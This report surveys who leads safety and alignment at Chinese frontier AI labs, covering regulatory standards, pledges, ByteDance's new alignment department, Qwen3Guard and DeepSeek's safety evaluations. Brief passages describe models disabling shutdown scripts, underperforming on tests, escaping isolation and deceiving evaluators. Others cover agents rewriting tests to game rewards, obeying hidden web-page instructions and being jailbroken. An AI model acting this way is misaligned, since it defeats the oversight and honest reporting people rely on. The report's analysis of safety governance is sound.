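# Who leads safety and alignment work at China's frontier AI labs

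## What Chinese rules and industry pledges ask of a lab's safety staff

China has several frontier labs, which are companies or units of companies that train general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability. Their safety work ranges from keeping political and sexual content out of a chatbot's answers to testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the people in charge of it are seldom public figures. As of December 2026, Yan Lin heads a department at ByteDance Seed dedicated to alignment, which means training and testing a model so that it acts as its developers and users intend. The appointment became public in October. At five other leading labs, outsiders have to infer who is responsible from company statements, legal duties, signatures and the author lists of papers.

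ByteDance, which owns TikTok, founded its AI research team, Seed, in 2023. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models. DeepSeek, a start-up led by Liang Wenfeng, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its reasoning model. Zhipu sells its GLM models largely to businesses. Moonshot, a start-up backed by Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language, speech and video models.

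Chinese job titles are hard for outsiders to interpret because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The country's main standard for generative AI uses "security requirements" in its own English title, but translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). They chose "safety" because they judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems and has less to do with deliberate abuse or sabotage. A team with *anquan* in its name may therefore defend servers against intruders, screen outputs for banned content, or train models not to deceive people.

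### Three kinds of evidence

A reported appointment is the most direct evidence that someone leads safety work, because it gives a name, a date and a reporting line. 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, relayed an account of an internal ByteDance email that put Yan Lin in charge of Seed's new safety and alignment department, reporting to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. A report like this cannot establish how many staff or how much computing power the department has, or whether its head can hold back a model from release.

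Legal or signed responsibility is a duty that a law, standard or pledge gives to a company or one of its officers. It shows who answers to the regulator if something goes wrong, but that person may well be a chief executive or lawyer who has never run a safety test.

Authorship of safety papers shows who did technical work and for which employer at the time, but it is poor evidence of rank. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, lists a March 2026 paper by Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance and others on testing the safety of language models in science. The paper shows that people at ByteDance took part, but not that any of them is the head of safety or that ByteDance runs the test before releasing a model.

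Drafting credits are even weaker evidence about a lab's safety staff. The 2025 standard lists Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax among its drafting organisations, but not ByteDance, Zhipu or Moonshot. Its preface also names several dozen individual drafters without their employers, so a reader cannot tell which of them DeepSeek sent.

### The filing and its tests

A company generally has to register a generative AI service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering it to the Chinese public. This registration, called the filing, is based on interim measures from 2023 that govern the services directly. Supporting technical documents turn the measures into specific, practical requirements, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

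The earlier of these documents, TC260-003, dates from February 2024 and is named after TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, and providers use it to assess themselves, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a plain-text copy of the English translation. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. In CSET's translation of the older document, the keyword library and the banks of test questions are in the main body, under "other requirements", while the newer document has them in an appendix marked "for reference".

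Safety staff start by sampling the training data at random before they collect it from a website or dataset. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy" information, they must not collect from that source. They sample again after collection and then filter everything that remains. In the reference assessment, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent should be clean. Software checks at least 10 percent of all the data, and at least 98 percent of what it checks should be clean.

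The provider then builds its test material around 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred, and promoting violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial misconduct, harm to individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

| Test material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
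|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions that probe generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each listed subject, among them China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender | Monthly |

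A hypothetical lab is testing a new text chatbot. Its testers draw 1,000 of the 2,000 questions, the smallest sample the standard allows, and find that 93 answers contain one of the 31 risks. The other 90.7 percent are clean, just above the required 90 percent. In a sample of 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, it refuses 288, or 96 percent, against a minimum of 95 percent. In a sample of 300 that it should answer, it refuses 18, or 6 percent, against a maximum of 5 percent. The chatbot fails because its outputs must meet every expected result to count as compliant, though it would have passed if it had refused three fewer harmless questions.

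That last test keeps a lab from passing the others simply by having its model refuse anything that touches on politics. The lab has to teach the model to tell a question about the history of an ethnic group from an incitement to hatred against it. The scoring otherwise treats different kinds of failure alike, so an answer that incites subversion and an answer that gives away a trade secret each count as one failure in a thousand.

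After launch, the provider must watch for malicious inputs, suspend users who keep entering illegal content, handle complaints, and assess the model again after every important update. It must also employ enough monitoring staff for the scale of the service.

The only "person in charge" the standard requires a provider to designate is one for intellectual property in training data, whom assessors are supposed to interview. It has no equivalent clause for a head of model safety or alignment. The standard also leaves unclear whether the filing form calls for an officer responsible for algorithm security. If it does, the standard's transparency rules would not make the officer's name public, because they require disclosure of the service's uses, its limitations, the models behind it and the personal data it collects, but not its staff.

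A Chinese lab needs many people in content security, the work of keeping a model's outputs within Chinese law. Staff have to update the keywords every week and the questions every month, in every language and medium the service supports. Human reviewers must approve each piece of data used to train a model to respond safely, and nobody may review an item they labeled. Most of this work grows with the size of the service.

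The standard requires a lab to treat the safety of outputs as a main measure of quality during training, and it suggests safety fine-tuning as one way to improve them. But none of the 31 risks concerns a model that hides its abilities from testers or resists correction, so a lab could pass every test without any alignment researchers working on either problem. This seems to have shaped how labs are organised. According to 杨's report, Chinese labs had mostly folded safety and alignment into company-wide compliance until ByteDance set up its new department. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that regulators still focused mainly on information security and content, and gave much lower priority to catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

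It is unclear how strictly labs follow the standard. Its "GB/T" prefix marks it as a recommended national standard, but companies have a strong reason to meet it because it is meant to support the filing. CSET (2025) questioned how closely Chinese companies would follow such standards while rushing to develop new models.

### Rules on human-like services and ethics committees

On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued final rules on human-like AI services such as AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's comparison with the December 2025 draft shows that the agencies narrowed the scope to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exempted tutoring bots and productivity assistants. They also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal. Providers must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and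 contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final rules are stricter than the draft on children. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, must get parental consent for users under 14, and must build separate modes for different age groups.

Alibaba and ByteDance afterwards withdrew agent features from their products. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks or plays a lasting role with some independence. A company can comply with this kind of rule by removing a feature without changing the underlying model. Product managers and compliance lawyers probably make that decision, and their work is weak evidence about a lab's alignment research.

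Another measure from the same month comes closer to creating a safety post. On 2 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions finalised rules requiring companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final version drops. Certain high-risk projects need a further round of expert review. But companies may outsource reviews to service centres, and much depends on supporting standards that two government-linked institutes had yet to write when Concordia AI described the rules.

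### Loss of control in Governance Framework 3.0

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Of the official Chinese documents covered here, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses it most fully. The committee released the framework under the CAC's guidance on 14 September, at the opening of national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

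The previous edition had already addressed catastrophic risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted its warning about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the danger comes from the people who obtain that knowledge. Version 3.0 gives considerable space to the behaviour of models themselves. Its preface says that AI has begun to show self-accelerating improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The risks it lists as inherent in models include taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, concealing real abilities and refusing users' instructions. A separate box describes reported cases of models altering or disabling shutdown scripts to keep working, underperforming on purpose once they detected a test, and breaking out of isolation into real outside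 systems to raise their scores.

These are close to the concerns that alignment researchers anywhere would list. TC260 also sets out a principle on preventing loss of control, which is that China should build up laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. The document includes safety guidelines for model developers and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

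The framework is guidance without the force of law, and TC260 states its aim as building practical consensus. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, says the CAC has been in no hurry to pass new binding law since its generative AI rules and keeps its influence through these yearly updates. Still, because the framework was prepared under the regulator's guidance, a safety researcher at a Chinese lab can now cite it, but not the standard behind the filing, to support a request for a budget to test whether models resist shutdown.

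### The Seoul and AI Industry Alliance commitments

Labs' promises about severe risks, and about the staff to deal with them, are mostly voluntary. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led a domestic counterpart called the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed.

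Singer (2025) compared the two pledges in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and found that they overlap a good deal. Signatories of both promise to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking or provoking them to find failures before others do. They also promise to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to build organisational structures for the security of frontier systems. This last promise is the closest either pledge comes to requiring a lab to have a safety team.

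The main difference concerns red lines. A Seoul signatory commits to identifying risk thresholds that its models should not cross and to planning what it will do if one does. The Chinese text puts more weight on securing data and critical infrastructure, and includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show support for AI companies. To apply thresholds, a lab needs staff who can measure dangerous capabilities and someone with the authority to act on the results.

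Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The British government later added MiniMax and 01.AI, a smaller Beijing start-up, to its list of signatories. DeepSeek signed the December 2024 commitments. Zhipu must have signed them too, because Singer counts 16 of the 17 firms as new to such promises and Zhipu was the only one that had signed earlier. Singer names no executive who signed for either company.

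The Chinese commitments were reissued in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the name of the China AI Safety & Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions had launched the association around the Paris AI summit that February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation in the new version, and notes that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The reason is not public. DeepSeek therefore signed only the 2024 text, though its absence from the reissue does not mean it withdrew that signature.

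AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Neither pledge is legally binding, but the Chinese one may matter more than that suggests, because the alliance has anticipated regulation before. Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and a joint pledge that the alliance's working groups produced in 2019 and 2020. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the alliance has since brought 13 Chinese companies into a further set of commitments, on agent safety.

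## ByteDance and Alibaba: safety teams inside large technology companies

ByteDance and Alibaba employed moderators, security engineers and compliance lawyers long before they had chatbots. Those employees can do much of the work behind a filing, so a large safety staff at either company is weak evidence that anyone is working on the behaviour of the model itself. ByteDance has had a named person in charge of that work since October 2026. At Alibaba, the Qwen team and several group-level bodies share the work, and it is much harder to tell who is responsible.

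### ByteDance's alignment and preparedness department

The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, first reported Seed's new department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, on 13 October 2026, citing an internal email. Preparedness means work on severe risks from advanced models, such as cyberattack, biological or chemical misuse, and loss of control. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), Yan Lin (严林) leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui (吴永辉), and the department was to take in members of Seed's Responsible AI team and some of its Chat team.

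The department's staff will write specifications for how models should behave, build safety evaluations, carry out alignment training, develop protective systems and monitor risks. ByteDance wants them to make agents safer and to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The aim stated in the email, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), is for advanced models to carry out tasks effectively while staying within safety and authorisation limits.

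On 14 October Seed advertised ten research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. 凤凰网's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agenda. The groundwork includes rules of conduct for models and a scientific system for evaluating them. Seed also wants better safety training at every stage of a model's development: pretraining on a vast body of data, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Models will automatically attack and defend against one another so that each weakness found can be used to improve training. For risks that nobody has yet identified, Seed hopes to find training methods that carry over to unfamiliar situations, along with ways to detect a failure, block it and trace its cause.

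Seed promised the team computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Reports of the promise give no figure, and "comparable" could refer to the department's total or to each researcher's share, which would be very different amounts. Seed has about 1,000 people, according to an estimate in 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* (2026), so the ten posts equal roughly 1 percent of its staff. The department will be larger than that because of the transfers.

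The Paper also described Seed as the first frontier lab in China to set up a standalone safety and alignment department. The claim is The Paper's own and concerns only how labs are organised. It would hold even if another lab had more or better safety researchers spread across its training teams. AsiaOne wrote that major Chinese developers rarely disclose a dedicated safety and alignment effort.

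### Who can stop a release at Seed

Zheng Jiayi (2026), in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, noted that ByteDance had not disclosed whether the new department takes part in release reviews, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. These powers would matter if, for example, its evaluators found that a new agent, in 2 out of 100 trials, obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page and sent out a user's private file. Evaluators with a veto could delay the agent's release, but if they could only advise, the product team could choose whether to fix the problem or ship anyway.

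Seed's structure hints at who would settle such a dispute. *字节Seed大重组* (2026), a column by the commentator Tech商业, describes five top-level departments under Wu. Seed formed four of them around August 2026 and added Yan's in October.

| Department | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang (李成刚) | Supplying data for pretraining |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu (唐晟宇) | Reinforcement learning and reasoning |
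| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia (秦禹嘉) | Agents and models for business use |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia (朱文佳) | Conversation models for consumers |
| Model-Alignment & Preparedness | Yan Lin (严林) | Safety and alignment |

On this account, Yan has the same formal rank as the people who prepare models for products. A disagreement with Qin over an agent, or with Zhu over a chatbot, would presumably go to Wu. But Wu also has to make Seed's models competitive. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, expects them to catch up with the state of the art in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to 虎嗅网's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026). That gives Wu a strong reason to avoid delaying releases, whatever he thinks of the safety case.

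Huang Wenhao (黄文灏), who ran model evaluation at Seed, had recently left when the department was set up, according to the same Tech商业 column. He oversaw evaluation in general, which guides training decisions, so he was not really Yan's predecessor. But safety and capability tests often need the same infrastructure, and it is unclear how the department and the evaluation team will divide it.

Agents are the most likely reason for the timing, because an agent with access to someone's email can act on a misread request, not just give a bad answer. Seed2.1, released in June 2026, can handle files, call tools and set up software environments, and ByteDance offers it through its Doubao chatbot, a coding product and its cloud service. Zheng cites an estimate of 382 million active Doubao users that month, though many will never have used an agent.

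Regulators had moved in the same direction in May, when the CAC and other agencies issued guidance under which users keep the final say over an agent's decisions and the agent may not exceed its authorisation. The guidance also calls for behavioural limits, attack detection and third-party evaluation. Much of this overlaps with Yan's remit, but Zheng doubts that regulation alone explains the reorganisation. Seed gives a commercial reason, calling safety and alignment a core capability that decides whether models can be deployed at scale.

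### Yan Lin and Wu Yonghui

Little is public about Yan's career. Tech商业 gives Yan's previous job as 豆包大模型校准负责人, roughly "head of calibration for the Doubao model". "Calibration" is an unusual title, and it may have covered anything from the tone of the chatbot's answers to its refusals. The source is a contributed column, so the title may not be accurate.

A paper by Chen, Fan and colleagues on Seed-Thinking-v1.5, a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time, includes a "Lin Yan" among its authors. The same name comes last on a ByteDance paper about reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In reward hacking, a model learns to earn high scores without doing what the scores were meant to encourage. This is probably the same person, since the name and employer match, but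 no public statement connects them. If so, ByteDance chose someone from core model training over a specialist in policy or content security. Such a person would know how to change a model's behaviour, though neither paper is about biological misuse or loss of control.

Wu is much better known. He joined Google in 2008 after his doctorate and stayed for almost 17 years, working on search ranking, machine translation and large language models. In 2023 he became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on the Gemini models. He moved to ByteDance in early 2025 as head of foundational research at Seed, reporting to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). Zhu Wenjia, who had led Seed until then, kept responsibility for applications and began reporting to Wu in October 2025.

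雷峰网 reports that Wu spoke individually with more than 100 core researchers after he arrived and found that Seed's groups worked together poorly. He had them share data and code and meet more often. The August 2026 reorganisation went further by merging teams that did similar work. The alignment department fits this pattern because it puts people from at least two teams under one head.

### The Responsible AI team and its earlier work

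ByteDance had safety researchers well before October 2026. Its older research division, AI Lab, dates from 2016 and had a responsible AI group. When Wu took over foundational research in early 2025, that group moved into Seed along with AI Lab's work on robotics and science. Li Hang (李航), a senior figure from AI Lab, also began reporting to Wu then. Yan's department has therefore inherited a team that is older than Seed or nearly as old.

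*Trustworthy LLMs*, a 2023 survey by Liu, Yao and colleagues with Li Hang as the last author, is a fair sample of what ByteDance's researchers were doing then. It divides the trustworthiness of language models into seven areas: reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, adherence to social norms, and robustness. The researchers split these into 29 narrower topics and tested models on eight of them. Models with more alignment training generally did better, but the benefit varied considerably by topic, which is a reason to test each one separately.

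The survey treats alignment mainly as a question of what a model writes. The new department has to deal with the actions of models that have access to passwords and can run code, and it is not obvious how far the older methods still apply.

### Wang Yinglei's data and safety department

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a separate top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei (王赢磊), a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming. This department ranks alongside Seed, while Yan's is inside Seed.

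The department reportedly works mostly on data. According to TechNode, it grew out of a global data team from 2023 and finds, synthesizes and cleans data for ByteDance's foundation models, sets data standards and evaluates data quality. 虎嗅网 adds that Fu Yue (傅越) had run the data team and that Wang took over after it became a top-level department.

None of those tasks is alignment research, though some of them affect safety. Removing illegal material from training data is content security, while removing detailed instructions for making pathogens may reduce a model's ability to help with a biological attack. Wang's background in platform responsibility also suggests that content rules are part of the job. The public descriptions do not establish whether Wang's staff test finished models, or how they share work with Yan's. Yan is the person to ask whether a Seed model might deceive its testers,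 and Wang is the better person to ask where its training data came from.

### Qwen's leadership and Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen team has published substantial safety work, but people credited on it have since left. Lin Junyang, long the public face of Qwen, left in March 2026. Tech Buzz China's *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026) reports that he and Yu Bowen, who led Qwen's post-training, both left on 4 March. Eight days later, Yu joined ByteDance Seed to lead post-training for a team working on visual models and multimodal interaction. Labs do much of their alignment work in post-training, so Alibaba lost someone important to safety.

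The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team's main safety paper, lists both men as authors and Zhao Haiquan as first author. Both men have left, so the author list is a poor guide to who is responsible for the current models.

Qwen3Guard is a family of models that a company can run beside its chatbot to classify what users ask and what the chatbot replies. Earlier tools usually sorted text into "safe" and "unsafe". Zhao and colleagues added a third label, "controversial", for material whose harmfulness depends on the setting. A tutoring service for children might block everything with that label, while a service for adult researchers might allow it, and neither would have to retrain the classifier. The models also classify problems by type, including violence, sexual content, self-harm, personal data and politically sensitive topics. The inclusion of political topics shows how closely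 content security and other safety work are joined in Chinese products.

To find controversial material, the team trained some classifiers to be strict and others to be lenient, then looked for items on which they disagreed. This avoids asking people to label every borderline case, but the "controversial" label then partly reflects the classifiers' uncertainty. The classifiers can also agree on a wrong label.

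The family has two versions, each available in three sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Both cover 119 languages and dialects. The generative version reads a complete prompt or response and outputs its classification as text. The streaming version classifies each token, or fragment of text, as the chatbot produces it, and can interrupt an answer before the user sees the rest. Training it requires data showing where a response becomes unsafe. To create this data, the researchers had models complete partial responses many times. If the completions were nearly always unsafe, they treated the partial response as already unsafe.

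In the team's own tests, Qwen3Guard matched or beat comparable classifiers on English, Chinese and multilingual benchmarks, for both prompts and responses. The researchers also used its classifications as a reward when training a Qwen model, and they penalised needless refusals to keep the model from refusing everything. China's filing standard also tests for excessive refusal.

A classifier like this has limits as a safeguard. It classifies text, but an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. Alibaba also releases many Qwen models with open weights, so anyone can download them, modify them and run them without the classifier.

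Alibaba unveiled new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed, as Thorbecke (2026) reported on 1 December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. With a closed model, Alibaba can filter requests on its own servers, suspend abusive users and correct faults after release. It can also charge for access, and Thorbecke does not establish whether safety or revenue was the stronger motive. She also does not describe how the guardrails work, so saying that they include Qwen3Guard would be a guess.

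### Alibaba's group-level bodies

Alibaba also has an AI governance laboratory, AAIG, outside the Qwen team. Its best-known safety paper is *Oyster-I* (2025), by Duan, Liu and colleagues. Xue Hui is listed last, a position that often goes to a senior researcher, so it is reasonable to associate Xue with the laboratory's research, though Xue's current title is unclear.

In the paper, Duan and colleagues argue against relying on refusals. Most safety training assumes a malicious user, but they point out that some dangerous questions come from people in distress. Someone who asks about a lethal dose and is refused may rephrase the question or go to a worse source. The researchers trained a model to anticipate how a user will react to each possible reply and to steer the conversation towards something safe and useful, an approach they call constructive safety alignment.

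They found that the model came close to GPT-5 on a benchmark for constructive replies and resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) better than other open models. The first result is less impressive because the same group designed both the method and the benchmark. The approach seems right for companion and counselling products. It is riskier when the model mistakes a malicious user for a distressed one, because a constructive answer may help that user do harm.

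Alibaba also set up a technology ethics committee in 2022, several years before the April 2026 rules made such committees compulsory for AI companies. Because the committee has a duty to review projects, it has a more formal basis for influencing a model than a research laboratory does. The company's security departments deal with intrusions, fraud and banned content across its shopping and cloud businesses, and their staff may well handle parts of a Qwen filing.

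It is unclear how much any of these bodies can affect a Qwen release. *Oyster-I* shows that AAIG can develop an alignment method, and Qwen3Guard shows that the Qwen team can build safeguards itself. Neither paper is evidence that AAIG, the ethics committee or a security department has ever delayed or changed a Qwen model before launch.

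## DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax: who answers for safety at the start-ups

Start-ups have fewer layers of management between the founder and the model than ByteDance or Alibaba, but they also disclose less about who does what. As of early December 2026, none of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to have publicly named a head of safety or alignment. The nearest accountable person at each is whoever can order or stop a release. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate records, gives a good idea of who that is.

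| Company | Nearest accountable person | Basis of control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Holds 81.6 percent of the Chinese operating company |
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng, chief executive, with Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2 percent |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive | Holds 51.8 percent of the Chinese operating company |
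| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, chairman and chief executive | Had 72.1 percent of votes when the company listed |

These figures show who could overrule a safety team, but not who runs one.

### DeepSeek

Liang is unusually free from investor control. The commercial investors who joined DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round reportedly took shares without votes, and the only outside vote belongs to a national AI fund with 0.28 percent. No investor could easily stop him from holding back a model for six months.

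Liang rarely speaks in public. The fullest record of his views comes from two interviews with Waves, part of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. In the second, he said DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and guessed that it might take two, five or ten years. He also said DeepSeek would not close its models, because secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead, and called open publication more a matter of culture than of business. His arguments for openness were about competition and attracting talent. He did not discuss loss of control or weapons in either interview, and no later statement by him on those risks is widely known.

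DeepSeek's most substantial safety publication accompanies its paper on the R1 reasoning model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. As corresponding author, Liang is formally responsible for the paper's contents, including the safety results. Guo, Yang and colleagues had released a first version in January 2025 without a comparable safety evaluation. They added information on safety after comments from the journal's reviewers.

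The team tested R1 with public collections of harmful requests, 1,120 questions of their own, prompts in 50 languages and jailbreaks. They rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's online service did better because it adds a filter, which checks each conversation against a list of risky keywords. If there is a match, another DeepSeek model decides whether to withdraw the answer.

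Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without that second layer. DeepSeek is committed to open weights, but Guo and colleagues were frank about the risks. They acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable, and that others could remove its protections with further training. The evaluation mostly covers harmful answers, though, and gives little idea of whether R1 would deceive its testers or resist correction.

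The January version of the paper also reports that R1 scored 63.7 percent on a Chinese test of short factual questions. It would have scored above 70 percent without safety training, which had taught it to refuse some of the questions. Short factual questions are rarely dangerous, so at least some of these refusals were probably for content security.

In 2026 DeepSeek turned to the safety of agents. Thorbecke reported that it had commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 15 October that DeepSeek had also described how it reduces reward hacking by agents. An agent learning to repair software, for example, might earn its reward when the program passes a set of tests. It can fix the bug, but it can also rewrite the tests or copy the answer from the project's history. If the scoring software checks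 only whether the tests pass, all these methods earn the same reward, and training strengthens whichever one the agent finds.

DeepSeek has commercial reasons to work on this, because customers have no use for an agent that fakes its results. The work also matters for alignment, because MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other settings.

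DeepSeek knew this problem from R1. For mathematics and code, Guo and colleagues mostly scored answers with fixed rules, because a model can learn to exploit a neural-network scorer. General helpfulness is hard to reduce to rules, so they used a neural scorer for it, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. They found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking.

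Two DeepSeek researchers have said much more than Liang about AI's effects on society, though both gave personal views, not company policy. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Chen Deli said he was positive about the technology but negative about its likely effect on society. He thought AI might take over most remaining human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should then defend the public.

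Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, published a blog post on 13 September 2026 that spread widely. According to Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu expected AI to match his own work within six months to a year. He kept going because he thought other companies would build the same systems even if he stopped or sabotaged the training. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a small minority, and he named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies he did not trust to share it. Someone with this view will tend to see releasing open weights as a safety measure in itself, but doing so does not address the danger described in DeepSeek's own R1 paper, which comes from the people who download the model.

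### Zhipu

Two people speak publicly for Zhipu, also called Z.ai. Zhang Peng runs the company, and Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, speaks most often about where the research is going.

Zhang's comments on superintelligence have mainly been about when it might arrive. In Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), he said that AI might surpass humans by 2030, but probably only in some respects, and that superintelligence was too vague an idea to tie to a date. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it, which fits Zhang's comments. An executive who expects only partial superintelligence has less reason to fund superalignment, the study of how people could control systems much more capable than themselves. It is unclear who, if anyone, leads such work at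 Zhipu.

Tang has said much more, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. On 17 September 2026 he announced that one of Zhipu's models had helped optimise the infrastructure it runs on. In under two weeks this tripled the amount of work the system could handle, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Tang said that Zhipu was still far from full recursive self-improvement but the smallest version of the loop already existed. Humans still set the goals, build the feedback environments and review every high-risk change.

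That last promise is the most concrete thing a Zhipu leader has said about oversight, but its effect depends on who decides which changes are high-risk. If engineers decide, their workload will grow with the number of changes the agents propose, and if a model does, the review will be only as reliable as that model. Tang has not said publicly whether engineers or a model will decide.

Speed is also easy to improve this way. Tang's team gave its agents feedback that was immediate, easy to obtain and objectively checkable, such as whether a calculation was correct or where the time was going. In one case, an agent traced a delay in moving data and cut the overhead from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent. Nobody has a test for a model's honesty that is as easy to run, so a loop like this may improve capability faster than alignment.

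Zhipu plans to use its models more in training their successors. The week before Tang's post, it had raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60 percent for recursive self-improvement. The next GLM model is to train in environments that the previous one built, on data that models largely generate and check, with human inspectors taking samples.

*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported on 2 November that Tang considered self-improvement a critical path to AGI but also a source of new risks to human oversight. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that keeping the whole world safe will need international cooperation. He has not said what countries should agree on, or what Zhipu would do without an agreement.

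Tang has been more definite about open weights. In July 2026, while Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, he argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A month later, Zhipu built a model that tested this belief.

Zhipu announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Zhipu reserved sensitive exploit features for these partners and gave the model safeguards against malicious requests.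 Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of open weights.

Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack, up from 24.4 for the previous model. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for its predecessor. The best American models still did much better on both tests.

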